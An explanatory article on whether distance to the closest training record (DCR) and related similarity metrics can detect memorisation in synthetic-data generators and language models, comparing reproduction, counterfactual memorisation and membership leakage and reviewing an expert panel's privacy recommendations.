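# Can distance to the closest training record detect memorisation in generative AI?

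## What the distance to the closest record measures

The distance to the closest record (DCR) measures how far an artificial record is from the nearest real record in the data used to train the model that generated it. The measure comes from work on synthetic data, which are artificial records, usually rows of a table, that an organisation shares or analyses in place of records about real people. For example, a hospital that cannot release its patient files might release a table of invented patients in which age, diagnosis and treatment are related roughly as they are in the real files.

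The invented rows come from a generator, a model that learns the overall patterns of a set of real records, called the training set, and then produces new records by random sampling. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) treats synthetic data as a subfield of generative AI that works on a much smaller scale than large language models. Image and language models are also generators, with pictures or passages of text as their records.

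A generator may store individual training records as well as general patterns, and later reproduce those records exactly or with small changes. Companies and researchers measure the distance to the closest record (DCR) to check for this, mostly to argue that a synthetic table protects the people in the training set. DCR is in some disrepute for that purpose. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, the expert panel convened by Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) advised against reporting privacy with similarity metrics alone. Whether DCR can still show that a generator has memorised its training data is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on how people measure it and what they compare it with.

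### Distance, ratio and exact matches

Write $T$ for the training set and $d(x,t)$ for the distance between a generated record $x$ and a training record $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{DCR}(x,T)=\min_{t\in T} d(x,t).$$

The distance to the closest record (DCR) is the smallest distance between $x$ and any training record. A DCR of 0 means that $x$ matches some training record exactly.

The formula does not specify the distance function. For tables, developers usually calculate distance column by column. SDV's *DCROverfittingProtection*, a documentation page for a software library for synthetic tables, describes a typical method. For a numerical column, the distance is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the column's range. For a categorical column, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they differ. The distance between two rows is the average over all columns. For example, in a table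 of age, sex and diagnosis where ages span 50 years, two patients aged 30 and 40, of the same sex but with different diagnoses, are (0.2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.4 apart.

Other distance functions are common. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (Platzer and Reutterer, 2021) sorts every value into a category and counts the columns in which two records differ. According to *Evaluate generator quality*, by MOSTLY AI, the vendor for which Platzer worked, the company's software turns each row into text, uses a neural network to represent the text as 384 numbers (an embedding), and measures the straight-line distance between embeddings. A DCR of 0.1 under one of these functions has no fixed relation to a DCR of 0.1 under another.

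Two close relatives of DCR usually appear beside it. The nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest training record, $t_1$, by the distance to the second nearest, $t_2$:

$$\mathrm{NNDR}(x,T)=\frac{d(x,t_1)}{d(x,t_2)}.$$

The ratio of the distance to the closest training record to the distance to the second closest lies between 0 and 1. A distance of 2 means little if the next training record is 2.1 away (a ratio of about 0.95). It means more if the next one is 40 away (a ratio of 0.05), because the generated record then resembles only one person in the training data. In *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) therefore interpret a ratio near 0 as a sign that the generated record is close to an outlier, an unusual record far from the rest.

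The identical match share is the proportion of the generated set $G$ that coincides with some training record:

$$\mathrm{IMS}(G,T)=\frac{|\{x\in G:\mathrm{DCR}(x,T)=0\}|}{|G|}.$$

The review *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (2023) presents distance-based measures as generalisations of the exact-copy measure. They extend the search to near copies.

### From distances to a verdict

A distance is hard to interpret on its own because it depends partly on how many columns the table has. With only a few columns, there are few possible combinations of values, so even a generator that has memorised nothing will produce records close to real ones. With hundreds of columns, records tend to lie further apart. Platzer and Reutterer make a similar point about exact matches. Real datasets contain duplicates, so a faithful generator should reproduce common records about as often as they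 occur, and a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for a leak.

Their remedy is a held-out set: real records from the same source as the training data that the generator never saw. These records give an idea of how much closeness to expect from coincidence alone. The usual pass rule, which Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, and Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, both describe, compares the low end of two lists of distances. With $H$ for the held-out set and $Q_{0.05}$ for the 5th percentile, the value below which the smallest 5% of a list falls, the generated data pass if

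$$Q_{0.05}\{\mathrm{DCR}(x,T):x\in G\}\;\ge\;Q_{0.05}\{\mathrm{DCR}(h,T):h\in H\}.$$

The same rule applies to the distance ratio. For exact matches, the data pass if $\mathrm{IMS}(G,T)\le \mathrm{IMS}(H,T)$. A strict evaluator calls a dataset private only if it passes all three tests.

Researchers who want a score in place of a verdict often report the mean distance,

$$\mu=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x\in G}\mathrm{DCR}(x,T),$$

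and take a higher value as better protection. Yao and colleagues note that this is common in papers that compare diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The mean in this form involves no held-out set, so it can rank generators trained on the same table but has no natural zero point for harm.

Platzer and Reutterer proposed a third reading, the share of generated records whose nearest real record belongs to the training set rather than to an equally large held-out set. If the generator has picked up nothing specific to its training records, this share should be close to 50%. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) reports the share with a correction for training and held-out sets of unequal size. *ReMIA* (2026) uses a variant that measures in the opposite direction, from each training record to the nearest generated record and to the nearest held-out record.

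Another method needs no held-out data because it compares the generated records with random noise. SDV's *DCRBaselineProtection* divides the median DCR of the generated records by the median DCR of uniformly random records. In the documentation's example, the medians are 0.124 and 0.210, which gives a score of 0.59. The synthetic data are therefore closer to the real data than noise is, but this should be true of any useful synthetic data, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model copied records.

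All of these go by the name of DCR, and "the data passed a DCR test" can therefore mean several different things.

### A worked example

Suppose a generator is trained on the ages of four people, who are 20, 30, 40 and 70. Four other people, aged 22, 33, 41 and 60, are held out of training. The generator produces the ages 25, 35, 55 and 70.

| Generated age | Nearest training age | DCR | Held-out age | Nearest training age | DCR |
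|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 or 30 | 5 | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| 35 | 30 or 40 | 5 | 33 | 30 | 3 |
| 55 | 40 or 70 | 15 | 41 | 40 | 1 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| **Mean** | | **6.25** | | | **4** |
| **Median** | | **5** | | | **2.5** |

The fourth generated record is an exact copy of the training record for the oldest person, who is also the outlier. The other three are far enough from every training record that, by both the mean and the median, the generated records still lie further from the training set than fresh real records do. An evaluator who looked only at these figures would miss the copy.

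The share-based reading also fails to detect the copy. The ages 25, 35 and 55 are all nearer to a held-out person than to a training person, so only one record in four is nearer to a training person, well under the expected half. SDV's score for overfitting, $\min(1,\,2(1-\text{share}))$, is therefore 1.0, its best possible value.

The minimum distance would have detected the copy, because it is 0 for the generated records and 1 for the held-out records. The identical match share would have detected it too, since one in four generated records matches a training record exactly and no held-out record does. The 5th percentile would also have worked, but only because the table is so small that this percentile is almost the minimum. Among 400 generated records, the 5th percentile is about the twentieth smallest distance, and a single copy barely changes it.

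The minimum distance can be small by coincidence. Many people are 70, so a generator could easily produce that age without having seen a particular 70-year-old's record. An exact match on a single column is therefore poor evidence of copying, while an exact match on forty detailed columns would be hard to explain any other way. DCR is calculated the same way in both cases, so judging whether a match is coincidental requires other information.

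### What a leak can consist of

Privacy researchers distinguish three things that an outsider might learn from synthetic data. As Pilgram and colleagues define them, identity disclosure means correctly assigning a person's identity to a record. Membership disclosure means finding out that a particular person was in the training set. If everyone in that set has HIV, for example, this reveals that person's diagnosis. Attribute disclosure means inferring a sensitive fact about someone from the data, typically by predicting it from facts the outsider already has, such as age and postcode.

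DCR does not correspond exactly to any of the three kinds of disclosure. Pilgram and colleagues found that papers using record-level similarity often do not state which kind it is meant to measure, though some explicitly use it as a stand-in for identity disclosure. Clover's *Privacy Metrics*, the documentation of a synthetic data package, suggests the same reading by listing DCR and the distance ratio under "Reidentification" and membership attacks in a separate category.

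Membership disclosure has a direct test, which is to try it. In a membership inference attack, someone playing the adversary takes a target record and tries to work out whether the generator trained on it. The version that Yao and colleagues use for older types of generator runs roughly like this:

1. Draw many datasets from a similar source, and put the target record into exactly half of them.
2. Train a generator on each dataset (these stand-ins are "shadow models") and have each one produce synthetic data.
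3. Count how many synthetic records match the target on various random subsets of columns.
4. Train a classifier to tell from those counts whether the target was in the training set.
5. Apply the classifier to synthetic data from fresh generators, half of which trained on the target.

The usual measure of such an attack's success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that the attack gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. If the attack scores two true cases 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, the true case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In the procedure above, the cases are generators that did or did not train on one particular target record. Each target record therefore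 has its own AUC, and a dataset can be safe for most people but unsafe for a few.

### Who uses it, and why

DCR is a standard commercial tool. For their paper on similarity metrics, Ganev and De Cristofaro reviewed public material from twelve synthetic data companies. Seven listed DCR, one of them as a component of other risk scores. Five listed the identical match share and three the distance ratio. Almost all claimed that their products comply with data protection law, although no established standard connects any of these metrics to a legal requirement. In their 2026 paper, they add that half of the leading vendors rely on similarity metrics alone, and that the European Commission used such metrics to assess synthetic data generated from cancer patients' records.

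Current software makes the measure easy to compute. MOSTLY AI's product holds back 10% of the original data and displays the average distance to training and held-out records side by side; its documentation gives example values of 0.075 and 0.077. *Disclosure Risk and Data Utility Metrics for Synthetic and Anonymized Data* (Templ, 2026) documents a package for the statistical language R. The package passes a dataset if at most 55% of the generated records lie nearer to training than to held-out data and a Wilcoxon test, which compares the two sets of distances by rank, finds no significant difference. The manual warns that a pass does not guarantee privacy.

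The main attraction of DCR is that it is easy to compute. An evaluator needs only the generated records, the real records and a distance function. Platzer and Reutterer promoted the fact that the evaluator doesn't have to retrain the generator or know how it works. Comparing every pair of rows can be slow on large tables, so SDV suggests using a random subsample, but membership attacks take far more computation. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models, used another 1,000 models for evaluation, and had to develop the attack afresh for each target record. When Ganev and De Cristofaro ran three established membership attacks against a single outlier, the running times ranged from one hour to 124 hours, depending on the attack and the generator. DCR is also easy to explain to a client, which probably helps vendors who have to show that their product is safe.

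Some users treat DCR as a test for memorisation as well as privacy. Templ's manual describes it as a way to detect whether synthetic data contain memorised or copied training records. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) plots the DCR of records from a table generator that had as few as 30 training examples. It finds no cluster of distances at or near zero and concludes that the generator does not memorise individual records. The plots support the narrower claim that the sampled output contained no verbatim copies. The broader conclusion also requires the assumption that whatever a generator has memorised will appear as a near-copy in the records it happens to produce.

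## Three things called memorisation

Whether memorised records always turn up as near-copies depends on which of three things a researcher means by memorisation. Reproduction means that the generator outputs a copy or near-copy of a training record. Counterfactual memorisation means that the generator's behaviour on a record depends on having trained on that record. Membership leakage means that the generator's outputs reveal whether a particular record was in the training set. The three often occur together but don't have to, and DCR directly measures only reproduction.

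### What each notion requires

Reproduction is a relation between an output and a training record. To look for it, an evaluator needs outputs, the training data and a rule for how near is near enough, such as a distance threshold. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a generated image as memorised if the distance to its nearest training image, divided by the distance to its second nearest, is below a fixed cut-off. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) uses a statistical definition, data-copying, in which outputs in some region of the space of possible records lie systematically closer to the training set than fresh real records do. Data-copying is a property of a group of outputs, so finding it does not identify which training record was copied.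 Both definitions apply regardless of why the outputs are close to the training data.

Counterfactual memorisation is defined by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with a certain record and one trained without it. The idea comes from Vitaly Feldman's work on classifiers, which are models that assign labels. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A classifier trained on the picture can learn to answer "chair", but one trained on everything else will not, so the answer depends on that one example. DCR cannot detect this dependence by itself because it uses the outputs of only one model.

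Membership leakage means that an outsider can guess, better than chance, which records were in the training set. Distance can make this possible. If outputs are consistently nearer to training records than to other real records, a record with an unusually near output was probably in the training set.

However, outputs can reveal that a record was in the training set without resembling it, so a lack of near outputs does not rule out membership leakage. Suppose that a crude generator learns from four people aged 20, 30, 46 and 72 and only ever outputs their average age, 42. Without the oldest person, it would output 32. Someone who knows the other three ages can therefore tell that the 72-year-old was in the training set, even though every output is 30 years from that person's age and 4 years from the nearest training record. The generator has not counterfactually memorised the record either,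 in the sense that it never produces the age 72, whether or not that record is in its training set.

An attacker can also detect that a text was in a language model's training set when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to identify which texts in a pool had been used to train a model with 140 million parameters. Half of them had. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to be in the training set, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, meaning to recover from the model, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance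 of producing those tokens. The membership attack relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to each text, which someone with only its outputs would not have. Stronger attacks would not always make extraction possible. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) identifies cases in which a model memorises its data in a statistical sense but extraction is provably impossible.

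Conversely, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) argues that successful extraction always implies membership. This is true partly by definition. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) that extraction involves both getting the model to complete a text and checking that the text was in the training data.

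### A score for dependence on one record

Feldman's idea applied to classifiers, and van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapted it to generators. Their leave-one-out score for a training record $x$ is

$$M(x)=\log P(x\mid T)-\log P(x\mid T\setminus\{x\}).$$

Here $P(x\mid T)$ is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that the generator assigns to $x$ after training on the set $T$, averaged over training runs because training is random. The second term is the same quantity with $x$ left out of $T$. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 10 means training on $x$ makes it $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable. A score of 0 means leaving $x$ out has no effect on its probability, and a negative score means $x$ is more probable when the generator has not trained on it.

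A very simple generator, the kernel density estimate, helps to show what drives the score. It places a bell curve of width $\sigma$ on every training record, and it generates a new record by picking a training record at random and adding noise from that record's curve. Suppose that the only other training record anywhere near $x$ lies at a distance $r$ of several widths. Leaving out $x$ then divides the probability at $x$ by about $e^{r^2/2\sigma^2}$, so

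$$M(x)\approx \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A score of 10 requires the neighbour to be only about 4.5 widths away. If the training set instead contains $k$ exact copies of $x$, leaving one out gives $M(x)\approx\log\frac{k}{k-1}$, which is 0.001 for a thousand copies. The outputs near $x$ are equally close to it in both cases and differ only in how often they occur.

The score can therefore be high even when near-copies are rare. If training on $x$ raises the chance of a near-copy from one in a trillion to one in 45 million, the score is about 10, but a million outputs would probably contain no near-copies.

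Calculating the score exactly would mean retraining the generator several times for each record, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 162,770 training images. The practical estimate that van den Burg and Williams propose uses cross-validation:

1. Split the training set at random into ten parts.
2. Train ten generators, each on all the data except one part.
3. Repeat this with ten different random splits, for 100 generators in total.
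4. For each record, average the probability it receives from the 90 generators that trained on it, and separately from the 10 that did not.
5. Subtract the logarithm of the second average from the logarithm of the first.

The same 100 generators provide a score for every record. However, each generator is trained without a tenth of the data, rather than without a single record, so the estimate describes dependence within a somewhat smaller training set.

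The experiments used variational autoencoders, which learn to compress records into short codes and rebuild records from those codes. The median score was 97 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so a score of 10 is unremarkable there. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median was about 4. Scores may not be comparable between datasets, and van den Burg and Williams leave open what counts as a high score.

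Records with high scores were not always unusual. One image of a handwritten digit had a log-probability of about −178 when the generator had not trained on it and −97 when it had. The second value is about average for images of the same digit, so an evaluator who looked only at the finished model would find nothing unusual about this image.

For a comparison with distance, van den Burg and Williams calculated a nearest-neighbour ratio for each training image. With $G$ for a set of generated images and $H$ for an equally large held-out set, the ratio is

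$$\rho(x)=\frac{\min_{h\in H}d(x,h)}{\min_{g\in G}d(x,g)}.$$

A value above 1 means that some generated image is closer to $x$ than any held-out image, which would suggest memorisation. Distance was measured in a straight line between pixel values after halving the resolution. The ratio had no strong correlation with the leave-one-out score on CelebA, and no clear relation to it on MNIST at either of two training speeds. Noise in individual ratios probably doesn't fully explain this, because the comparison averaged the ratio over groups of records with similar scores.

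Van den Burg and Williams's explanation is that the two numbers measure different quantities. The score measures how much the probability around $x$ depends on $x$ being in the training set. The ratio measures how close one batch of outputs happened to come to $x$, and it requires a distance that is meaningful for images. They still think that nearest-neighbour tests may detect memorisation across a whole model, but they prefer the score for individual records. The experiments covered one type of generator and used a crude distance. A better distance might produce a closer relation between the two numbers, but it seems unlikely to remove the gap, since a generator can depend heavily on a record and still rarely output anything like it.

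### Counterfactual memorisation in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to text. They measured the share of tokens in a document that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. A document's score is the average share for models that trained on it minus the average for models that did not. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not.

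Unconventional text, such as passages in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages, scored highest, at around 0.65. Two news items about stock options, written from the same template, scored about 0.04. A model can learn the template from other items, so it predicts either of these two fairly well without having trained on it.

These models had only about 112 million parameters each, and training hundreds of large models is impractical. *TRAP* (2026) approximates the score with two models, the one under examination and a reference model trained on the same kind of data without the record. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses only the model under examination. It compares the probability of a passage's ending after its own beginning with the probability of the same ending after other, randomly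 chosen beginnings. In the paper's example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that exact sentence was in the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues checked this shortcut on 50 passages by retraining a small model without each one, and found a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. They then applied it to the largest Llama and OPT models they tested. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled as memorised failed the new criterion and were consistent with common phrasing. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the correlation is imperfect and comes from small models. Even 55% suggests that text matching alone greatly overstates how much a model depends on particular passages.

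Counterfactual memorisation can also fade during training. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 language models from scratch, in matched sets that differed only in one row of one training batch. Fifty steps after a single exposure to a 194-token passage, a model gave each token in it a roughly 4% higher probability (about 0.04 nats) than a matched model that had not seen it. At the end of training, some 9,300 steps later, they could no longer detect the effect for either of the two passages they tested. The evidence is weaker for one passage because the final test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.079 nats, which is larger than the original effect. For the other passage, the threshold was 0.025 nats.

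### Four test cases

The table applies the three notions to four situations. DCR, or a distance calculated the same way, can be close to 0 in all four.

| Case | Reproduction | Counterfactual memorisation | Membership leakage | What DCR would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage that occurs 1,000 times in the training data | Yes | Almost none for any one copy | Yes for the passage, no for any one copy | 0 or close to it |
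| An isolated record that alone supports a region of the generator's distribution | Only if the generator produces outputs there | High | Likely, if the outsider has outputs from the region or the model's probabilities | Small if the sample includes such an output, otherwise no sign |
| A generic output close to many training records | Depends on the rule for a near-copy | Almost none | No | Small |
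| A chance match with a record outside the training data | No | None | No | 0 if the evaluator wrongly includes the record, otherwise possibly large |

Duplicating a record makes a model more likely to reproduce it but lowers the record's leave-one-out score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. Some records had four near-duplicates, mostly with a single token of the answer changed. Leaving out one of these records raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on that record by 0.495 on average, compared with 1.410 for unique records. Yet the models came much closer to reproducing the answers that had near-duplicates, with an average BLEU score (overlap with the true answer, from 0 to 1) of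 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Zhang and colleagues also found that the counterfactual score in news text fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

The low score in these cases comes from leaving out one record at a time. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment on 177 email addresses that a language model had memorised with the help of overlapping text elsewhere in its training data. After the researchers removed the overlapping text and retrained the model, it had memorised only 10 of them. The memorisation depended on a group of records. If a person's address occurs in a thousand documents, the relevant comparison for that person is probably with a model trained on none of them. The number of copies does not affect DCR, which is an advantage over the leave-one-out score for finding reproduction.

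DCR may miss memorisation of an isolated record because the evaluator never samples an output that would reveal it. In a kernel density estimate with 100,000 training records, each output has a one in 100,000 chance of coming from the isolated record's curve. A batch of 1,000 outputs therefore has only about a 1% chance of containing one, however high the record's leave-one-out score. Sule and colleagues derive an upper limit on counterfactual memorisation in diffusion models that grows with the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour in the training set. This limit is consistent with isolated records having the largest effects, but does not show that they do. They call the result a plausibility argument, and their experiment, which left out the ten most memorised images together, did not test the role of distance separately. DCR also does not measure this distance, which is between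 two training records.

A generic output, such as a standard legal disclaimer, is close to many training records because those records resemble one another. Removing any one of them would change little, and the output doesn't show which of them the generator trained on. A fixed distance threshold would classify the output as a near-copy. The ratio rule that Sule and colleagues use would not, because the nearest and second-nearest training records are about equally far from the output. This seems the right result for a disclaimer, but the same rule would also miss a near-copy of a private letter if the training data contained several slightly different versions of it.

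The chance match arises when someone compares outputs with a record that may not have been in the training data. For example, a photographer might find a generated image that looks like one of their own without knowing what the generator trained on. Liu and colleagues tested how often a language model can match a text that has been deleted from its training data. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first half, deleted them, and trained a new model from scratch. When they deleted only exact copies, the new model still completed up to 40% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 1,000 sequences, in which the model OLMo-2-1B also still completed a significant fraction.

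Few of these matches were due to chance. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of the passages that the new model could still complete, and found near-duplicates of every one. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share of passages completed fell to about 1%, and those were mostly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. An exact match with a long, unpredictable text is therefore good evidence that the model learned the text from somewhere, though not that the training data contained an exact copy.

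Liu and colleagues also produced such a match on purpose by fine-tuning models on many altered versions of a recent text, each with about half of its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then complete the original word for word. The model learned the whole text from its training data, but DCR would be large if distance were measured by counting differing tokens, because every altered version differs from the output in about half of its tokens.

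## The expert panel's objections, and whether they apply to memorisation

The best-known advice against DCR comes from the expert panel that Pilgram and colleagues convened. The panel asked what closeness reveals about a person rather than whether a generator has copied a record, so its reasons may not apply to memorisation.

### How the panel reached its recommendations

The study ran from February to November 2024 and appeared in the journal *Patterns* in July 2025. It began with a critical review, for which Pilgram and colleagues took four recent reviews of how researchers evaluate synthetic data, went back to the papers those reviews covered, and ran simulations to see how the metrics behave. They sorted the metrics into four groups: record-level similarity (which includes DCR), membership disclosure, attribute disclosure, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one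 person's record can affect a generator's output. Experts from privacy and health regulators in six countries commented on the background report from this review but did not vote.

Thirteen of the 20 experts invited then rated statements based on the report, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The organisers found candidates through the editorial board of the journal *Transactions on Data Privacy*, the committees of the conference Privacy in Statistical Databases, and personal recommendations. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts score statements anonymously, see the group's scores, and then score again. Between rounds, the organisers reworded, dropped or added statements in response to comments, so the list went from 15 statements to 13 and then to 11. They had decided in advance to stop when the scores no longer changed significantly between rounds, which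 happened after the third round.

The rule for consensus was also fixed in advance. A statement had consensus if the interquartile range of its scores (the spread of the middle half) was at most 1, and the panel agreed with it if the median was also above 3. Ten of the 11 final statements met both conditions and became recommendations. The other suggested a reference value of 0.2 for a measure of membership disclosure. Its median was 3, so the panel's consensus was that it was unsure.

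The first five recommendations bear most directly on distance and matching.

| | Recommendation, in substance | Median | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Base measures of disclosure on the attributes that an adversary could know, which may be all of them | 4 | 0 |
| R2 | Calculate these measures for all records, not for a pre-selected "vulnerable" subset | 5 | 1 |
| R3 | Do not use stand-alone similarity metrics to report privacy in synthetic data | 4 | 1 |
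| R4 | Use current measures of membership disclosure only if the adversary would learn something new about targets from the same population as the training data | 4 | 0 |
| R5 | Report the F1 score, a common measure of success at inferring membership, relative to what an adversary could achieve by guessing | 5 | 1 |

In R3, "stand-alone" means that the metric is not part of a measure of membership or attribute disclosure. The recommendation therefore does not discourage using distances inside a simulated attack. In the final round, four panellists strongly agreed with this statement, seven agreed and two were neutral, according to the vote counts that Pilgram and colleagues published with the preprint. Nobody disagreed in any round.

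The study covered only tables in which each row describes one person, not images or text, although Pilgram and colleagues think their recommendations for good practice "very likely" hold there too. That remark is about reporting privacy, and the panel did not vote on whether distance can detect memorisation, in any kind of data. The vote is good evidence of what data privacy specialists think about privacy metrics, but the panel's reasons matter more than its vote when the question is memorisation.

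### The panel's reasons

Pilgram and colleagues give three reasons why similarity metrics fail to account for identity disclosure:

- A generated record can be close to a training record without making anyone more vulnerable, because the training record may carry little risk of identifying anyone.
- One generated record can be the closest to several training records, which may carry a different risk from being the closest to only one.
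- A match on attributes that an adversary already knows, such as age and sex, need not extend to sensitive ones, such as a diagnosis.

All three objections concern inferring identity disclosure from closeness. In the background report, Pilgram and colleagues are more favourable to similarity metrics as a measure of copying. They trace these metrics to the idea that synthetic data should not replicate the training data, and they call such replication "memorization". They conclude that most of the metrics measure the risk of reconstruction, which they treat as a prerequisite for identity disclosure but distinct from it.

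Reconstruction in this sense is close to reproduction, so the report gives some support to using DCR to look for memorised records. However, Pilgram and colleagues did not examine that use, so the argument that follows applies their premises but is not one of their findings.

### Common records

The background report illustrates the first of these reasons with a table of 1,000 people and two yes/no attributes: whether the person is female, and whether they are an expert in privacy metrics. If the four possible combinations are equally common, about 250 people share each one, and someone who finds a matching synthetic record has a 1 in 250 chance (0.004) of linking it to the right person. The risk of identity disclosure is very low, even though every synthetic record has a DCR of 0.

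Identifiability does not matter when the aim is to detect reproduction. A model can reproduce a record that describes one person, 250 people or nobody. For example, a language model that outputs a long software licence word for word has reproduced the licence, although this reveals nothing about any person.

The two-attribute table is still a problem for DCR because, with so few columns, a generator can match every record without copying any. To judge whether a match is a copy, an evaluator needs to know how likely the generator would have been to produce the record without training on it.

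In tables, the likelihood that a generator will reproduce a real record without copying it depends largely on how many people share that record. Suppose 20 people in a population of 100,000 have identical records. A generator that had learned the population's distribution perfectly, without copying anyone, would produce this record about twice in every 10,000 outputs, so one or two matches in that many outputs would be unremarkable.

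Text is different, because a passage can be common in the training data and still be hard to guess. The software licence may occur thousands of times, but a model that had never seen it would almost certainly never write it. An evaluator therefore shouldn't dismiss a match as coincidence just because the training data contain many copies of the passage.

One of the panel's simulations shows that identity risk can vary even when every synthetic record is a copy. Pilgram and colleagues created populations of 100,000 in which the number of people sharing each record ranged from 1 to 20. They drew datasets of between 10 and 10,000 people, held out a fifth of each dataset, and produced the "synthetic" data by resampling the remaining records, so every synthetic record was an exact copy. The share of exact matches with the training set was 100% whether a record matched one person or 20. This share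 therefore gave no information about identity risk, but it correctly indicated copying every time. Because the simulation was designed to produce only copies, it does not show how well DCR works on a generator that copies only occasionally.

The share of generated records that also matched a held-out record reflected identity risk only when the dataset was large. For example, if 20 people share each record and the held-out set contains 2,000 people, about 32% of the copies will also match a held-out record. With only 20 people held out, the figure is about 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from the 0% expected when every record is unique. A memorisation test has the same problem, because a common record can look rare when few records are held out, and a coincidental match can then be mistaken for a copy.

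Another option is to count only matches with training records that are unique in the training set. The panel did not vote on this measure, called replicated uniques, but Pilgram and colleagues discuss it and point out that a record can be unique in a dataset without being unique in the population. In the example of 20 identical people among 100,000, a random dataset of 1,000 that includes one of them has about an 83% chance of including none of the others. Counting only unique records therefore makes coincidental matches less likely but doesn't rule them out.

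### One output near several training records

The concern about shared neighbours depends partly on the direction of measurement. Pilgram and colleagues note that if an evaluator finds the nearest generated record to each training record, one generated record may be nearest to many training records, while other generated records are left out of the calculation. DCR usually starts from the generated records instead, so the training records are the ones that may be shared or left out.

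A generated record that lies equally close to several training records has two main explanations. The generator may have produced something like an average. For example, if two people are 30 and 34, a generated age of 32 is two years from both and copies neither. Alternatively, the training data may contain the same record more than once, and the generator may have copied it. This is a serious possibility because duplication tends to make copying more likely.

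The distance between the training records helps to separate the two. Most distances used for tables obey the triangle inequality, so for a generated record $x$ and training records $t_1$ and $t_2$,

$$d(t_1,t_2)\le d(x,t_1)+d(x,t_2).$$

If $x$ is within 0.01 of both training records, the records are at most 0.02 apart. They are therefore nearly the same, and $x$ cannot be an average of two clearly different records. If they are duplicates of one detailed record, copying is likely. If they describe different people who happen to be alike, the output may only reflect a common pattern.

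Some of the usual refinements of DCR handle duplicates badly. The nearest-neighbour distance ratio can miss near-copies of records that have near-duplicates. With exact duplicates, both distances can be 0, which leaves the ratio undefined. Pilgram and colleagues also describe a rule that flags a training record if the nearest generated record is closer to it than any other training record is. This works for copied outliers. However, if a training record has an exact duplicate, the distance between the two is 0 and no generated record can be closer, so the rule will never flag that record, however often the generator copies it.

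Excluding duplicated records may be justified in a privacy assessment because their identity risk is low, at least if the duplicates describe different people. In a search for memorisation, it leaves out some of the records that the generator is most likely to reproduce. Merging duplicates before calculating the ratio would avoid this, as long as the evaluator keeps the full training set to measure how common each record is.

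### Partial copies

The background report gives an example of matches that do not always extend to sensitive attributes. An adversary knows the age, sex and body mass index of three patients, and finds a synthetic record that matches each patient on these attributes. The remaining columns, which contain two types of medicine and a medical event such as a heart attack, are right for one patient, partly right for another and wrong for the third. The adversary has singled out all three patients but has learned correct medical details about only two.

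Whether a model has reproduced a training record does not depend on which columns an adversary knows. If the distance covers the whole record and is 0, every column matches and the objection does not apply. If the distance is above 0, the objection becomes one about detecting partial copying, because an average over columns does not show which columns match or how surprising the matches are.

Suppose a table has 20 categorical columns. One generated record copies ten detailed columns from a particular patient, including the exact date of admission and a rare diagnosis, and differs in the other ten, so its distance from that patient is 0.5. Another generated record matches a patient on 14 broad columns, such as sex and smoking status, and differs in six, so its distance is 0.3. If no other patient is closer to the first record, DCR ranks the second as closer to the training data, even though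 the first contains the copied material. Similar problems arise when a model inserts a copied paragraph into a long new document or a copied face into a new scene.

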